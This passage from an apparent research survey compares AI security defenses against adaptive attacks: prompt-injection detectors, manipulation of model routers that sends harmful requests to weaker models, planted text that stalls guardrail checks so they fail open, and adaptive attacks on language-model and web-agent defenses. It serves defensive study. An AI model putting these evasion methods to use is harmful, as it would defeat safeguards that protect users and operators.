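Prompt injection detectors have a similar problem. Many reject any input that contains an injected instruction, even if the model would have ignored it and finished the user's task. Anyone who can add a clumsy injection to a document can then block its use. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a defense that refuses only when it predicts that the model would obey the injection.

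BASIS uses the model's attention heads, components that each divide a total weight of 1 among the tokens the model has read. For each head, let S_ins be the weight on the developer's instructions and S_data the weight on the untrusted material, both measured at the last token of the input. BASIS computes

ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data),

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. If a head puts 0.45 on the instructions and 0.15 on the data, then ρ = 0.75. If an injection shifts these weights to 0.20 and 0.40, ρ falls to about 0.33.

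Two linear probes read these ratios from all the heads. One estimates the probability p_exist that the input contains an injection, and the other estimates the probability p_breach that the model would follow it. BASIS applies the rule

refuse if p_exist > τ_p and p_breach > τ_b.

Both probes run before the model starts its answer.

Qin and colleagues tested BASIS with Qwen3-8B on classifying text as positive or negative. With the simplest prompt template, the model ignored the injection in 322 of 500 attacks. Ordinary detectors rejected between 89% and 100% of these 322 inputs, while BASIS rejected 12.4%. BASIS let through successful injections in 1.6% of all attacks. With the two strongest templates, the model resisted every attack, and BASIS rejected almost no inputs.

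It did less well on other tasks. Averaged over six models, it rejected 31% of the harmlessly injected inputs in translation, compared with 9% in the first task. It also requires access to the model's attention weights, which customers using a commercial model through an API usually don't have.

The researchers also gave attackers access to the probes' scores. Attackers who used GCG to optimize suffixes to lower p_breach took over the model and evaded BASIS in 24% of 50 attempts, compared with 0.6% for ordinary attacks. In the other three adaptive tests, BASIS stopped every injection that would otherwise have succeeded.

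Those three tests were successes for an attacker who only wants a refusal. BASIS rejected at least 49 of the 50 inputs in each, so the user's task failed almost every time. BASIS prevents weak injections from causing unnecessary refusals, but it still refuses when an injection is strong. An attacker could also look for text that raises both scores whether or not the model would obey it, but Qin and colleagues didn't test such attacks.

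A defense can avoid this outcome by neutralizing the injection and letting the task continue. CounterSteer attempts this by weakening the effect of instructions in untrusted text. A system could also remove the suspicious passage and process the rest, but an attacker might then be able to choose which passages the system removes.

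## Manipulating model routing and the cost of safety checks

Attackers can do more than trigger refusals. Some systems pass certain inputs to a different model, and some safety checks run much longer on certain inputs. An attacker who can influence either process may be able to increase someone else's bill, make their answers worse, or get a harmful request to a model that is more likely to answer it.

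### Routers and their three abuses

Companies use routers to save money. A large model can cost many times as much per query as a small one, and the small one handles easy queries well enough. A router is a classifier that reads each query and picks the model. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, describe the usual design, in which a scoring function S estimates how difficult a query x is:

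send x to the strong model if S(x) ≥ τ, and to the weak model if S(x) < τ.

The operator uses a sample of typical queries to choose a τ that sends a certain share of queries, such as half, to the strong model. This works like a filter, except that the signal measures difficulty instead of danger.

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three abuses of model routing. In cost escalation, added text raises the score of an easy query, so the operator pays for the strong model. In quality hijacking, added text lowers the score of a hard query, so the user gets a worse answer. In a safety bypass, a user lowers the score of a harmful request to reach a weak model that is less likely to refuse.

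Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker who carries out cost escalation and quality hijacking by intercepting other people's queries and adding text to them. Shafran and colleagues suggest a more ordinary motive. If an application charges a flat price because its router sends most queries to a cheap model, a user who gets every query sent to the expensive model receives more than they paid for.

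### Pushing queries to the expensive model

Shafran and colleagues searched for strings of ten tokens that raise a router's score when placed before any query. Finding one took between 6 and 31 minutes on average, depending on the router. When the attacker had white-box access, the strings sent 73% to 100% of the queries meant for the weak model to the strong model instead, across four open-source routers. Strings built on one router and used on another that the attacker had never queried redirected about 70% of these queries on average, but only 16% in the least successful case.

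The strings didn't make the answers noticeably worse. On a set of school math problems, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67% because the strong model was better at math.

The results on commercial routers in late 2024 were mixed. On Unify, the strings moved 79% to 91% of the weak model's queries and raised the total cost by a factor of about 1.7. On NotDiamond, they moved only 15% to 21%. On OpenRouter, some strings sent every query to a more expensive model, which raised the cost more than eightfold, and others had no effect.

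Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference in cost. Suppose the strong model costs r times as much as the weak one, and the router normally sends it a share q of queries. Sending everything to the strong model multiplies the total cost by

r / (1 − q + q·r).

If r = 20 and q = 0.5, which is about the share of queries Unify had sent to its strong model, the cost rises by a factor of 1.9, and no value of r can raise that factor above 2. If q = 0.04, the share OpenRouter had sent, the cost rises by a factor of 11. An attacker can therefore increase costs by a larger factor when the router normally saves a lot of money.

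A perplexity filter at first caught 97% of the altered queries for one router, with 3% false positives. After Shafran and colleagues added perplexity to their search for strings, the filter caught none of the queries altered with a new string, and the new strings still moved most queries to the strong model in nearly all tests. The researchers also suggest watching for users whose queries go to the strong model unusually often, but an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, as with BPJ.

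### Pushing queries to the weaker model

The strings that raised scores rarely lowered them. When Shafran and colleagues used them on unfamiliar routers, an average of 1.2% of queries moved accidentally from the strong model to the weak one. Attackers with white-box access could also downgrade queries deliberately. Strings designed to lower the score moved between 1% and 80% of queries, depending on the router and the type of question.

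Zhang and colleagues tested both directions on the same four routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral as the weak one. The attacker could see the router's scores. For each direction, the table gives the share of queries normally sent to one model that switched to the other. The last column gives the share of 250 harmful prompts that the whole system answered before and after the attack.

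| Router | Math, to strong | Math, to weak | Harmful, to weak | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small text classifier | 98.6% | 74.2% | 23.4% | 45.2% → 52.4% |
| Matrix factorization | 99.2% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 42.8% → 73.4% |
| Similarity to past queries | 89.6% | 71.4% | 44.8% | 45.2% → 58.9% |
| Language model | 85.8% | 10.4% | 8.7% | 40.4% → 39.5% |

Zhang and colleagues think pushing queries down to a weaker model is harder because adding odd text tends to make a query look more complex. This may be why the attack slightly backfired on the language-model router. But readable text, written by another language model without access to the router's scores, raised the rate of harmful answers with that router from 40.4% to 50.8%.

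The choice of model accounts for almost all of the damage in the worst case. On their own, Mixtral answered 76% of the harmful prompts and GPT-4o answered 10.4%. After the attack, the matrix factorization router sent 96.2% of them to Mixtral. If rerouting were the only effect, the system would answer 0.962 × 76% + 0.038 × 10.4% ≈ 73.5% of the harmful prompts, and it answered 73.4%. Rerouting therefore can't make the system much less safe than the model with the weakest safeguards. If both models had equally good safeguards, rerouting would do little to help an attacker get harmful answers.

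### Harmful requests that go to the weaker model anyway

Users may not need to manipulate the router to get harmful prompts sent to a weaker model. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested routers on 50 harmful prompts, both plain and disguised with two existing jailbreak methods. Three open-source routers sent 4%, 8% and 48% of the prompts to the strong model, and two commercial routers from Amazon sent 10% and 69.3%.

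In the open-source tests, the weak model, Mistral-7B, complied with every attack. GPT-4o refused all the plain requests but complied with 60% of those that used persuasion. If the 4% figure holds for plain requests, a system with that router would answer about 96% of the requests that GPT-4o alone would have refused.

The routers seemed to estimate difficulty largely by subject. They sent nearly all programming and math questions to the strong model, including trivial ones. They may therefore classify a harmful request in ordinary prose as easy. Fifty prompts is a small sample, and the results varied a lot between routers. Still, training a router only to predict which model gives the better answer does not teach it to send dangerous requests to the better-protected one.

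Zhang and colleagues also cite a news report that users got harmful answers from GPT-5 by adding a short, ordinary phrase that made its router choose a faster, less secure model. They didn't reproduce this.

### The RerouteGuard detector

To protect routers, Zhang and colleagues built RerouteGuard, a detector that screens queries before they reach the router. They trained it on pairs of queries to recognize whether both are of the same kind (both normal or both manipulated). RerouteGuard compares each new query with several normal ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons show a difference.

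The paper reports that RerouteGuard detects over 99% of existing rerouting attacks, with an average false positive rate below 2.5%. These results are strong, but an attacker who optimized text against both the detector and the router could evade detection more often, as happened with perplexity filters. An attacker who can add text to other people's queries might deliberately use an obvious trigger so that RerouteGuard blocks those queries. RerouteGuard also has nothing to detect when a harmful request goes to the weak model without any added text.

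### Fallback

Fallback is also a kind of routing, but its classifiers detect danger instead of difficulty. Sending a dangerous request to the less capable model is supposed to be safe because that model's answers would be less useful for causing harm. An attacker therefore has little reason to trigger fallback on their own requests, but could use it to make someone else's answers worse.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5 or Opus 5.5* explains the current rules for switching models. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can both fall back to Opus 4.8 on offensive cybersecurity requests. Opus 5.5 also falls back to Opus 5 on some requests about biology or about developing frontier language models. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning are blocked without a fallback.

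When a classifier flags a request, the system reruns it on the less capable model, shows the user a notice, and labels the answer with that model's name. The conversation then stays on that model unless the user switches back. Text the user never typed, such as a file or a search result, can cause the switch, as on Fable 5.

A single planted sentence could therefore affect a whole conversation. If a user opens a shared document in the first of 30 messages and doesn't switch back, the other 29 answers also come from the less capable model. Switching back may not help, because the safeguards can trigger again while the original request is still in the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing the message, but this won't solve the problem if the planted text is in an attached file, and the user may not know which file to remove.

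With the notice, the user at least knows that something has happened and can switch back, start a new conversation without the file, or report the mistake. A user whose query goes through an ordinary router may have no way of knowing that a weaker model answered. But the notice doesn't help much if an agent is working unattended and nobody sees it.

Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. This prevents an unwanted downgrade, but an attacker can still use planted text to stop the work. API customers get a refusal when a request is flagged, unless they have set up fallback themselves.

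No one seems to have publicly documented deliberate abuse of fallback. Neither the Opus page nor Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable 5.1* describes anyone planting text to cause a switch. The closest known attacks are the malware comments meant to provoke refusals, and similar text could presumably trigger fallback too. This would usually do less damage than a refusal, since the user still gets an answer. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that over 95% of sessions involved no fallback, so a sudden increase in fallbacks for one user or document might stand out.

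### Degradation without a notice

Anthropic at first hid from users a safeguard that made Fable 5 less effective at some requests without switching to another model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the first version of the system card, Anthropic's description of the model's tests and safeguards. Fable 5 would still answer requests about developing frontier language models, but the safeguard would make it less effective by modifying the prompt, applying steering vectors or using a small amount of extra fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

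*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics thought a tool should either do what a user asks or tell them that it won't. Anthropic announced the reversal within about a day of the launch. Its *System Card* (2026) records the change on June 11, and flagged requests now visibly fall back to an Opus model.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation, which was mostly about probing. Anthropic said that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", and that making them robust takes time. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and so release the model quickly with few false positives. Anthropic then called this "the wrong tradeoff". A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while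 the company refined its classifiers.

Hiding a safeguard makes it harder to probe, although an attacker could still compare answers from several models. But hiding it also makes it more damaging when an attacker triggers it in someone else's work. Planted text about training language models might have made Fable 5 worse at a user's unrelated task, with no label or notice to explain why.

### Making a safety check run too long

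Attackers can also exploit the time a safety check takes. Before an AI agent clicks a button or runs a command, a guardrail often has to approve the action. Many guardrails are language models that read the user's task, the material the agent has seen and the proposed action, then write an analysis and give a verdict. This helps them catch dangers that depend on context, but the agent has to wait, and each token of the analysis costs money.

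*From Shield to Target* (June 2026) describes an attack that makes a guardrail's analysis extremely long. The attacker only needs to place text where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. Earlier attacks planted puzzles to prolong a model's reasoning, but they lengthened a guardrail's analysis by at most 20%, because the guardrail treated the puzzles as material to inspect. The new attack plants text that resembles the guardrail's own safety analysis, which the guardrail then continues as part of its task.

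The researchers developed the text on one small open model. The text made the analysis 13 to 63 times as long across eight models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Many of these models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small or already old by 2026, so newer ones might respond differently.

The largest slowdown was 148-fold, when a single check took just over 12 minutes in a system of several cooperating agents. Slowdowns in that system averaged about 10-fold when the planted text arrived in a tool's output and 8-fold when it arrived in a message from another agent. When several agents shared a guardrail, one agent with planted text made the others wait about two minutes.

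Text planted in a software project can keep causing delays until someone removes it. In tests with a coding agent, the most effective place was the README file, which agents tend to read early. The paper estimates that text planted there would increase the time spent on security checks in a typical task from about 138 seconds to over 59 minutes. The text would also delay other developers' agents.

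### Failing open and failing closed

An operator can limit the extra computation an attacker can cause by stopping each check after a fixed time or number of tokens. If a web agent's check normally takes 1.28 seconds and the limit is 30 seconds, an attacker can make it take at most about 23 times as long. But the operator then has to decide whether the system lets an action through when its check doesn't finish (*failing open*) or blocks it (*failing closed*).

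*From Shield to Target* compares failing open with failing closed on ten online shopping tasks. Without an attack, the agent completed five. Under attack, with a 30-second limit, it completed six when the system failed open and three when it failed closed. With only ten tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance, but the individual actions are more informative. Failing open let an agent enter payment details and submit an order during a task in which ten checks timed out. Failing closed blocked 34 of 55 actions.

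In that example, the user had asked for the purchase, so letting it through did no harm. But if the page had also contained an instruction to buy something else, the guardrail might not have reviewed that either. When a system fails open, an attacker can suppress the check by making it take too long, without having to make a dangerous action look harmless. The same delay becomes a triggering attack if the system fails closed, because the planted text then stops legitimate work.

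The paper concludes that the attacker wins either way, but one outcome can be worse than the other. A user can retry a blocked payment, while a fraudulent payment or a deleted file may be impossible to undo. Failing closed therefore seems sensible for actions like these, and perhaps failing open for harmless ones, such as scrolling a page. An operator could also pass unfinished checks to a faster classifier or a person, though attackers could then try to fool the classifier or flood the person with reviews.

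A low token limit reduces the delay an attack can cause, but it also cuts off honest cases that need a long analysis. A higher limit allows more delay, especially if several checks run on each action. ShieldAgent, a guardrail for agents that operate a desktop computer, runs three checks and normally writes about 504 tokens in total. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per check, it could write up to 12,288, or about 24 times the normal amount.

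ShieldAgent was also harder to attack, because its developers had trained it to give short answers. To make it write 18 times as much as usual, the researchers had to force it to continue past its normal stopping point, which someone who only controls a web page couldn't do. Guardrails that give brief verdicts are therefore one way to limit the extra computation. But they reason less, and slow reasoning allowed a guard to catch the disguised requests that Fairoze and colleagues used against faster classifiers.

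A more capable guardrail won't necessarily help. The paper argues that better models follow the planted structure more faithfully and so write more, but its results are mixed. In one web test, the same text slowed GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 27.6 but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by only 6.9. A standard prompt-injection detector didn't help either, because it gave the planted text almost no chance of being an attack.

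Operators can limit the damage to other users without solving the underlying problem. If each agent has its own share of the guardrail's capacity, one poisoned document should delay only the agent that reads it. A spending limit for each task would cap the bill from a long series of slow checks, but once the task reached that limit, the system would again have to fail open or closed.

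## Static and input-conditioned defenses under the same attacks

The attacks described so far show that input-conditioned defenses can fail, but not that static ones would have held up better. To compare the two, researchers have to attack both with similar effort, which they rarely do. The few comparisons don't consistently favor either kind. Defenses seem to do better when they depend on something the attacker can't change, such as which tools a system has or where text came from.

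### Nine defenses for image classifiers

The most direct comparison comes from Croce and colleagues, who tested nine defenses that adjust themselves to each image and compared each with the static classifier inside it. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories. The attacker had white-box access and, in all but one test, could change each color value by at most 8 levels out of 255. *Robust accuracy* is the share of images that a system still classifies correctly under attack.

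Seven of the defenses use *input purification*, which changes the image before the classifier processes it. AID-purifier, for example, uses a second network g to estimate how likely it is that someone has manipulated the image x. It searches for a small change δ that minimizes g(x + δ), and the classifier then labels x + δ. The other two defenses use *model adaptation*, which leaves the image alone and adjusts the classifier's parameters or internal state. Both approaches resemble conditional steering because something computed from the input determines the size and direction of the change.

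### Obscured gradients

Attacks on images usually follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. A purifier can make the gradient useless without making the classifier more robust. If the purifier takes 40 small steps, the gradient may shrink almost to zero or become enormous, and some kinds of step have no gradient at all. If the purifier adds random noise, the gradient changes from one run to the next. The attack then fails even though a harmful change exists, so the measured robust accuracy is too high. Researchers call this obfuscated gradients.

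One of the nine defenses, the "anti-adversary", only hindered gradient attacks. It alters each image to make the classifier more confident in the label it already predicts, which can't correct a wrong label. But when the classifier is very confident almost everywhere, different changes to an image affect its output almost equally, so gradient attacks have little to guide them. The developers reported a robust accuracy of 79.2%. Croce and colleagues used an attack that relies only on the final label and measured 66.6%, with or without the defense.

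Evaluators have several ways around obscured gradients:

- They run the defense normally but, when computing the gradient, treat it as if it returned the image unchanged.
- They average the gradient over many runs to cancel out the noise.
- They optimize an attack against the static classifier and then try it on the whole defense.
- They use an attack that needs only the label.

Even these methods can give wrong results. AutoAttack, a standard testing tool, returns the original image whenever an attack fails. Some developers used its output to test their defenses, so they were mostly testing on unaltered images. For one defense, this error made a loss of almost 2 points of robust accuracy look like a gain of 7.

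The table gives the results for all nine. The last column compares the time for one prediction with that of the static model.

| Defense | Reported | Retested | Static model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that settles into a stable state | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Correction of activations | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Purification by attacking every label | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
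| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Purification by label consistency | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Purification with a jointly trained discriminator | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Purification by comparing images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Denoising with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

None of the defenses improved a static classifier that was already robust, and four made it worse. Three of those losses were 2 points or less, which is close to no effect, but the loss with AID-purifier was 5.5 points. A purifier can do harm because it also changes images the classifier would have labeled correctly, and an attacker can look for images where this happens.

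The remaining four defenses started from classifiers with little or no robustness. Three each added less than 6 points, and one of those required 518 times as much computation. The generative denoiser added 33.7 points. But one of the static classifiers in the table scored 63% by itself because of *adversarial training*, in which developers train a classifier on attacks they keep optimizing against it.

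The defense that corrects activations is a forerunner of steering. It learns what activations look like on ordinary images and, for each new image, adds a correction at every layer to bring its activations closer to that pattern. Its developers argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because the attacker would have to push the corrections toward zero. Croce and colleagues found images that fooled the network without doing this. They treated the corrections as constants when computing the gradient of the final prediction, and the resulting attack worked with the corrections in place.

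That defense faced changes of at most 2 levels instead of 8, and its developers had reported 50% accuracy under attack. Croce and colleagues measured 34.5% when they repeated the original test, 9.5% with a simple adaptive attack, and 5.6% with a stronger one. An attacker may therefore not need to suppress a conditional steering defense if some harmful inputs still succeed when the defense is at full strength.

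Croce and colleagues still consider the general idea of input-conditioned defenses promising. They suggest that the extra computation these defenses need could become an advantage if it forced attackers to use even more.

### Later purifiers

Several later purifiers have also lost much of their apparent robustness. DiffPure, from 2022, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, which should also remove the attacker's changes. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 71.29%. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) reduced this to 51.13% with a better approximation of the gradient. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% with the full gradient and more averaging. Attackers may not need access to the purifier they target. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes images that were optimized against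 only one purifier but fool several in the same family.

A small programming error can make a useless purifier look excellent. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, reexamined CLIPure, whose two versions had reported robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0%. After they corrected the gradient, both fell to zero. Purifiers like CLIPure improve an image z in steps of the form

z′ = z − η∇L(z),

where L is low for images that look clean and η is the step size. To attack the purifier, one needs the derivative of this whole step, which is I − η∇²L(z), where I is the derivative of leaving the image unchanged. By default, a common programming tool treats ∇L(z) as a constant, which leaves only I.

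For example, suppose the attacker changes two pixels by a and b, and the purifier subtracts the average of the two changes, leaving (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2. Suppose also that the classifier's error grows by twice the first remaining change plus the second. The incomplete gradient is (2, 1), so the attack raises both pixels by 1 and the purifier removes the change completely. The correct gradient is (0.5, −0.5). An attack that follows it raises the first pixel by 1 and lowers the second by 1, the purifier removes nothing, and the error grows by 1.

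Wesego and Rooshenas's own purifier, TARO, may be an exception to the pattern. It combines several levels of denoising, and its strongest version adds a model of what attackers' changes look like. That version kept 87.5% robust accuracy when the attack used the full purification process. In a separate test on the same image dataset, static classifiers with adversarial training scored about 65% to 66%, and up to about 72% with a larger network.

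If this result holds, it would overturn the 2022 conclusion for at least one kind of image defense. But the developers ran the full test themselves, on only 128 images. The basic version of TARO scored about 88% under an approximate attack and 71% under the full one. The stronger version also relies on training with generated attacks, so an attacker might find changes that its training didn't cover.

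### Twelve defenses for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve language-model defenses, half of them static and half input-conditioned.

Three of the static defenses use fixed text. Spotlighting marks which text is trustworthy, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a prompt optimized against known jailbreaks. The other three static defenses, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model to resist attacks. In the main results, the attacks reached an ASR of at least 95% against all six.

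Four of the input-conditioned defenses are detectors: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against PIGuard. The other two input-conditioned defenses, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

Data Sentinel gives a model untrusted text and a secret to repeat, and raises an alarm if the model fails to repeat the secret. The attack got past this check by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. The attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defense and 95% when the attacker did. With that knowledge, the search found text that affected only the real run.

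Input-conditioned defenses seem to do slightly better in these figures, but Nasr and colleagues warn that results for different defenses aren't necessarily comparable. They mostly followed each defense's original evaluation and chose the attack they thought would work best. For eight of the defenses, though, they reported results on one benchmark, AgentDojo, with the same automated search and the same four models. The table averages these results over the models. "Tasks completed" is the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent finished.

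| Defense | Kind | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive attack | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18% | 93% | 69% |
| Spotlighting | Static | 14% | 86% | 65% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Static | 13% | 91% | 70% |
| Protect AI | Input-conditioned | 13% | 90% | 36% |
| PIGuard | Input-conditioned | 0% | 61% | 40% |
| PromptGuard | Input-conditioned | 16% | 91% | 69% |
| Model Armor | Input-conditioned | 16% | 78% | 57% |
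| MELON | Input-conditioned | 6% | 85% | 60% |

(MetaSecAlign, the eighth defense, served as one of the four models, so it has no row of its own.)

Nasr and colleagues describe the attack success rate against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching as rising from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. The 1% came from pairing Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, which resisted most of the fixed attacks by itself. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attacks succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting and 21% against sandwiching. The adaptive attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time against both defenses on three of the four models.

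PIGuard and Model Armor, both input-conditioned, did best under the adaptive attack, but they stopped agents from finishing many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such detectors would keep their advantage at an acceptable false positive rate. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting did about as well as PIGuard, with attacks succeeding 47% of the time compared with 49%, and the agent completed 76% of tasks with Spotlighting compared with 54% with PIGuard.

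Detectors slowed the search somewhat. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a successful attack took a median of 13 queries with no defense, 14 with either static prompt, and 20 to 46 with the input-conditioned defenses. Even 46 queries is very little work for an automated attacker.

### What the twelve results can show

The study is strong evidence that each defense, as tested, can fail under a determined attack, but much weaker evidence about whether static or input-conditioned defenses are harder to break. This is because an attack success rate close to 100% doesn't show how much weaker the attack could have been and still succeeded, and the only static defenses reported separately in the common test are two fixed prompts.

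The attacker also had an advantage against the detectors because, after each attempt, the search received both the detector's verdict and its confidence score, a number that a company would normally hide. Hiding the scores may not help enough, however, since attackers can also learn from yes-or-no verdicts. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write injections using only the outputs of the system it was attacking, and leading defenses remained vulnerable across 13 benchmarks.

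The static language-model defenses were also trained less thoroughly than the static image classifiers that did well in 2022. StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers train on attacks from a limited set of methods. Adversarial training on images worked because developers kept generating new attacks against the classifier as it learned. Nasr and colleagues say that only this kind of training has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the attacks it covers. Their results therefore don't show how well a static defense would do with equally thorough training.

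Success rates from human attackers are even harder to compare. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with over 500 participants, who together beat all 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, while the search beat 69%. Attacks sometimes succeeded more often with a defense than without one. On one model, 43.7% of submissions succeeded against Spotlighting, compared with 28.8% without it. This is probably because participants varied in skill and could submit as often as they liked, so the two rates came from different mixes of people and attempts.

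### Web agents under adaptive attack

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tests static and input-conditioned defenses side by side on agents that browse the web. The benchmark has 360 pages with pop-ups that look like ordinary sign-in or security notices. The button in each pop-up leads to a harmful download or to a page that the attacker controls. An attack succeeds if the agent downloads the file, types into a fake sign-in form or grants a permission. The adaptive attacker has a description of the defense and up to ten attempts per page to revise the pop-up.

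The researchers tested agents that see only screenshots and agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. The table gives average success rates for the adaptive attack.

| Type of defense | Screenshot only | Screenshot and page elements |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors and guards (input-conditioned) | 92.0% | 89.7% |
| Added instructions or examples (static) | 91.7% | 96.0% |

Neither type of defense gave much protection on average. Without any defense or adaptation, attacks already succeeded against the two agents 92.0% and 89.3% of the time. Both agents used the same small, eight-billion-parameter model, so a stronger agent might benefit more from a warning.

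The detector SnapGuard at first reduced the rates to 24.3% and 15.9%. Most of its alarms came from a check of a page's visual complexity, which the attack pages happened to trigger. After the attacker adjusted the pages, the rates rose to 78.3% and 80.6%. The best static defense shows the agent four examples of careful reasoning. With this defense, the rate for screenshot-only agents went from 36.9% to 69.8%, and the defense had no effect for the other agents.

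Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector on their attack pages. It stopped all of the original, unmodified attacks, but flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other, up from 1.1%. Someone who wanted to stop such an agent from working could often do so with an ordinary notice. The paper doesn't report a new adaptive attack on the retrained detector.

Part of the problem is that the harmful destination appears in the page's code but not in the screenshot, so a defense that reads only the screenshot must evaluate an innocent-looking pop-up without seeing where it leads. A rule that blocked downloads and sign-ins on unapproved sites wouldn't have to interpret the pop-up, but it would also stop the agent from using many legitimate sites.

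### Attackers who learn from earlier attempts

Models without an added filter can look very safe in a test that allows only one attempt. Jain, Hartmann and Li (*Adaptive Adversaries*, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another in 21 scenarios, such as getting a model to reveal a password or accept a forged review. The attacker saw how earlier attempts had gone, while the defender started afresh each time. In the first round, attacks succeeded in at most 1% of contests. By the fifteenth, the rates were 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and they were still rising.

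The attackers' success depended on learning from earlier attempts, not just on how many they made. In a smaller test with 15 attempts, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and those who couldn't won none. Successful attacks worked again 67.2% of the time when the researchers replayed them against the model they were developed on, but only 11.8% of the time against the others. A test that reuses attacks from another system will therefore miss many that an adaptive attacker would find.

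A fixed instruction helped in some scenarios. Jain, Hartmann and Li added a paragraph that told the defender to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. In two scenarios that relied on invented authority, they fell from 23 out of 90 to none. When the attacker tried to extract a password, it won 18 of 45 contests with or without the paragraph. This makes sense, since an attacker can get a model to leak a secret without contradicting its original task.

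Memory also helped the defender: in a test with 54 contests per condition, the attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defender could see the attacker's earlier attempts. Memory makes the defense depend more on its input, and seems to make it harder to beat. But the defender has to recognize that the attempts are related, and an attacker can prevent that by opening a new session or account.

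### PromptArmor

One input-conditioned defense did survive the adaptive attack its developers tried. PromptArmor (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-purpose language model to find injected instructions in whatever an agent retrieves, then deletes them and lets the agent continue. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 54.5% of the time without a defense and never when GPT-4.1 was the checker, which flagged only 0.56% of clean material. Agents also completed more of their tasks under attack, because PromptArmor removed the injected instructions instead of stopping the agent.

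For the adaptive test, Shi and colleagues used an automated tool that generates new attack templates and keeps the ones that work best. The five best templates it found when searching against PromptArmor succeeded 0.34% of the time. Against agents with no defense, the same templates succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 70.5% for templates found by searching against undefended agents. Adapting the attacks to PromptArmor therefore made them much weaker.

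But PromptArmor wasn't among the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked. They cite it as work that uses optimized attacks, but complain that such tests typically apply a general method without tailoring it to the defense. Data Sentinel and MELON had also done well in their developers' tests.

PromptArmor also depends heavily on a capable checker. With GPT-3.5, it missed 15.7% of contaminated material and flagged 11.2% of clean material. An open model with 0.6 billion parameters flagged 62.6% of clean material without reasoning and missed 75.7% of injections with reasoning. These results fit the theoretical concern about filters that compute much less than the model they protect, although the small model probably just understood the text less well.

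### Fixed permissions and the source of text

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) argues that defenses that remain effective under adaptive attack tend to use properties an attacker can't easily change, such as the source of a text. One of his own detectors, which compares new text with known attacks, partly supports this argument. It caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none after an attacker took account of how it compares texts.

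Permissions are the simplest such property. AgentDojo's Tool Filter selects the tools for a task before the agent reads any untrusted text, so an injection can't add a tool to the list. In Shi and colleagues' tests, 0.79% of attacks succeeded against the filter, but the agent completed 18.8% of its tasks under attack, compared with 64.3% without it. They suggest that the filter removed tools the agent needed. A fixed permission also doesn't prevent misuse of a permitted tool, such as paying a false bill.

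Nasr and colleagues left out defenses that have the agent plan before reading, including Tool Filter and CaMeL, because most of their attacks would have been certain to fail. In that sense, these defenses are much stronger than the twelve the researchers broke. But they only suit tasks where the agent can plan its actions in advance. An agent that has to read an email to find out what to do next can't follow a plan made before reading it. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing these defenses on such tasks.

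Software can also track where text came from. Munirathinam describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers that labels the inputs of models and tools by how trustworthy and how confidential they are. In a simple version of this idea, the user's request has the label 1, an outside web page has the label 0, and anything the system produces has the lowest label among its inputs:

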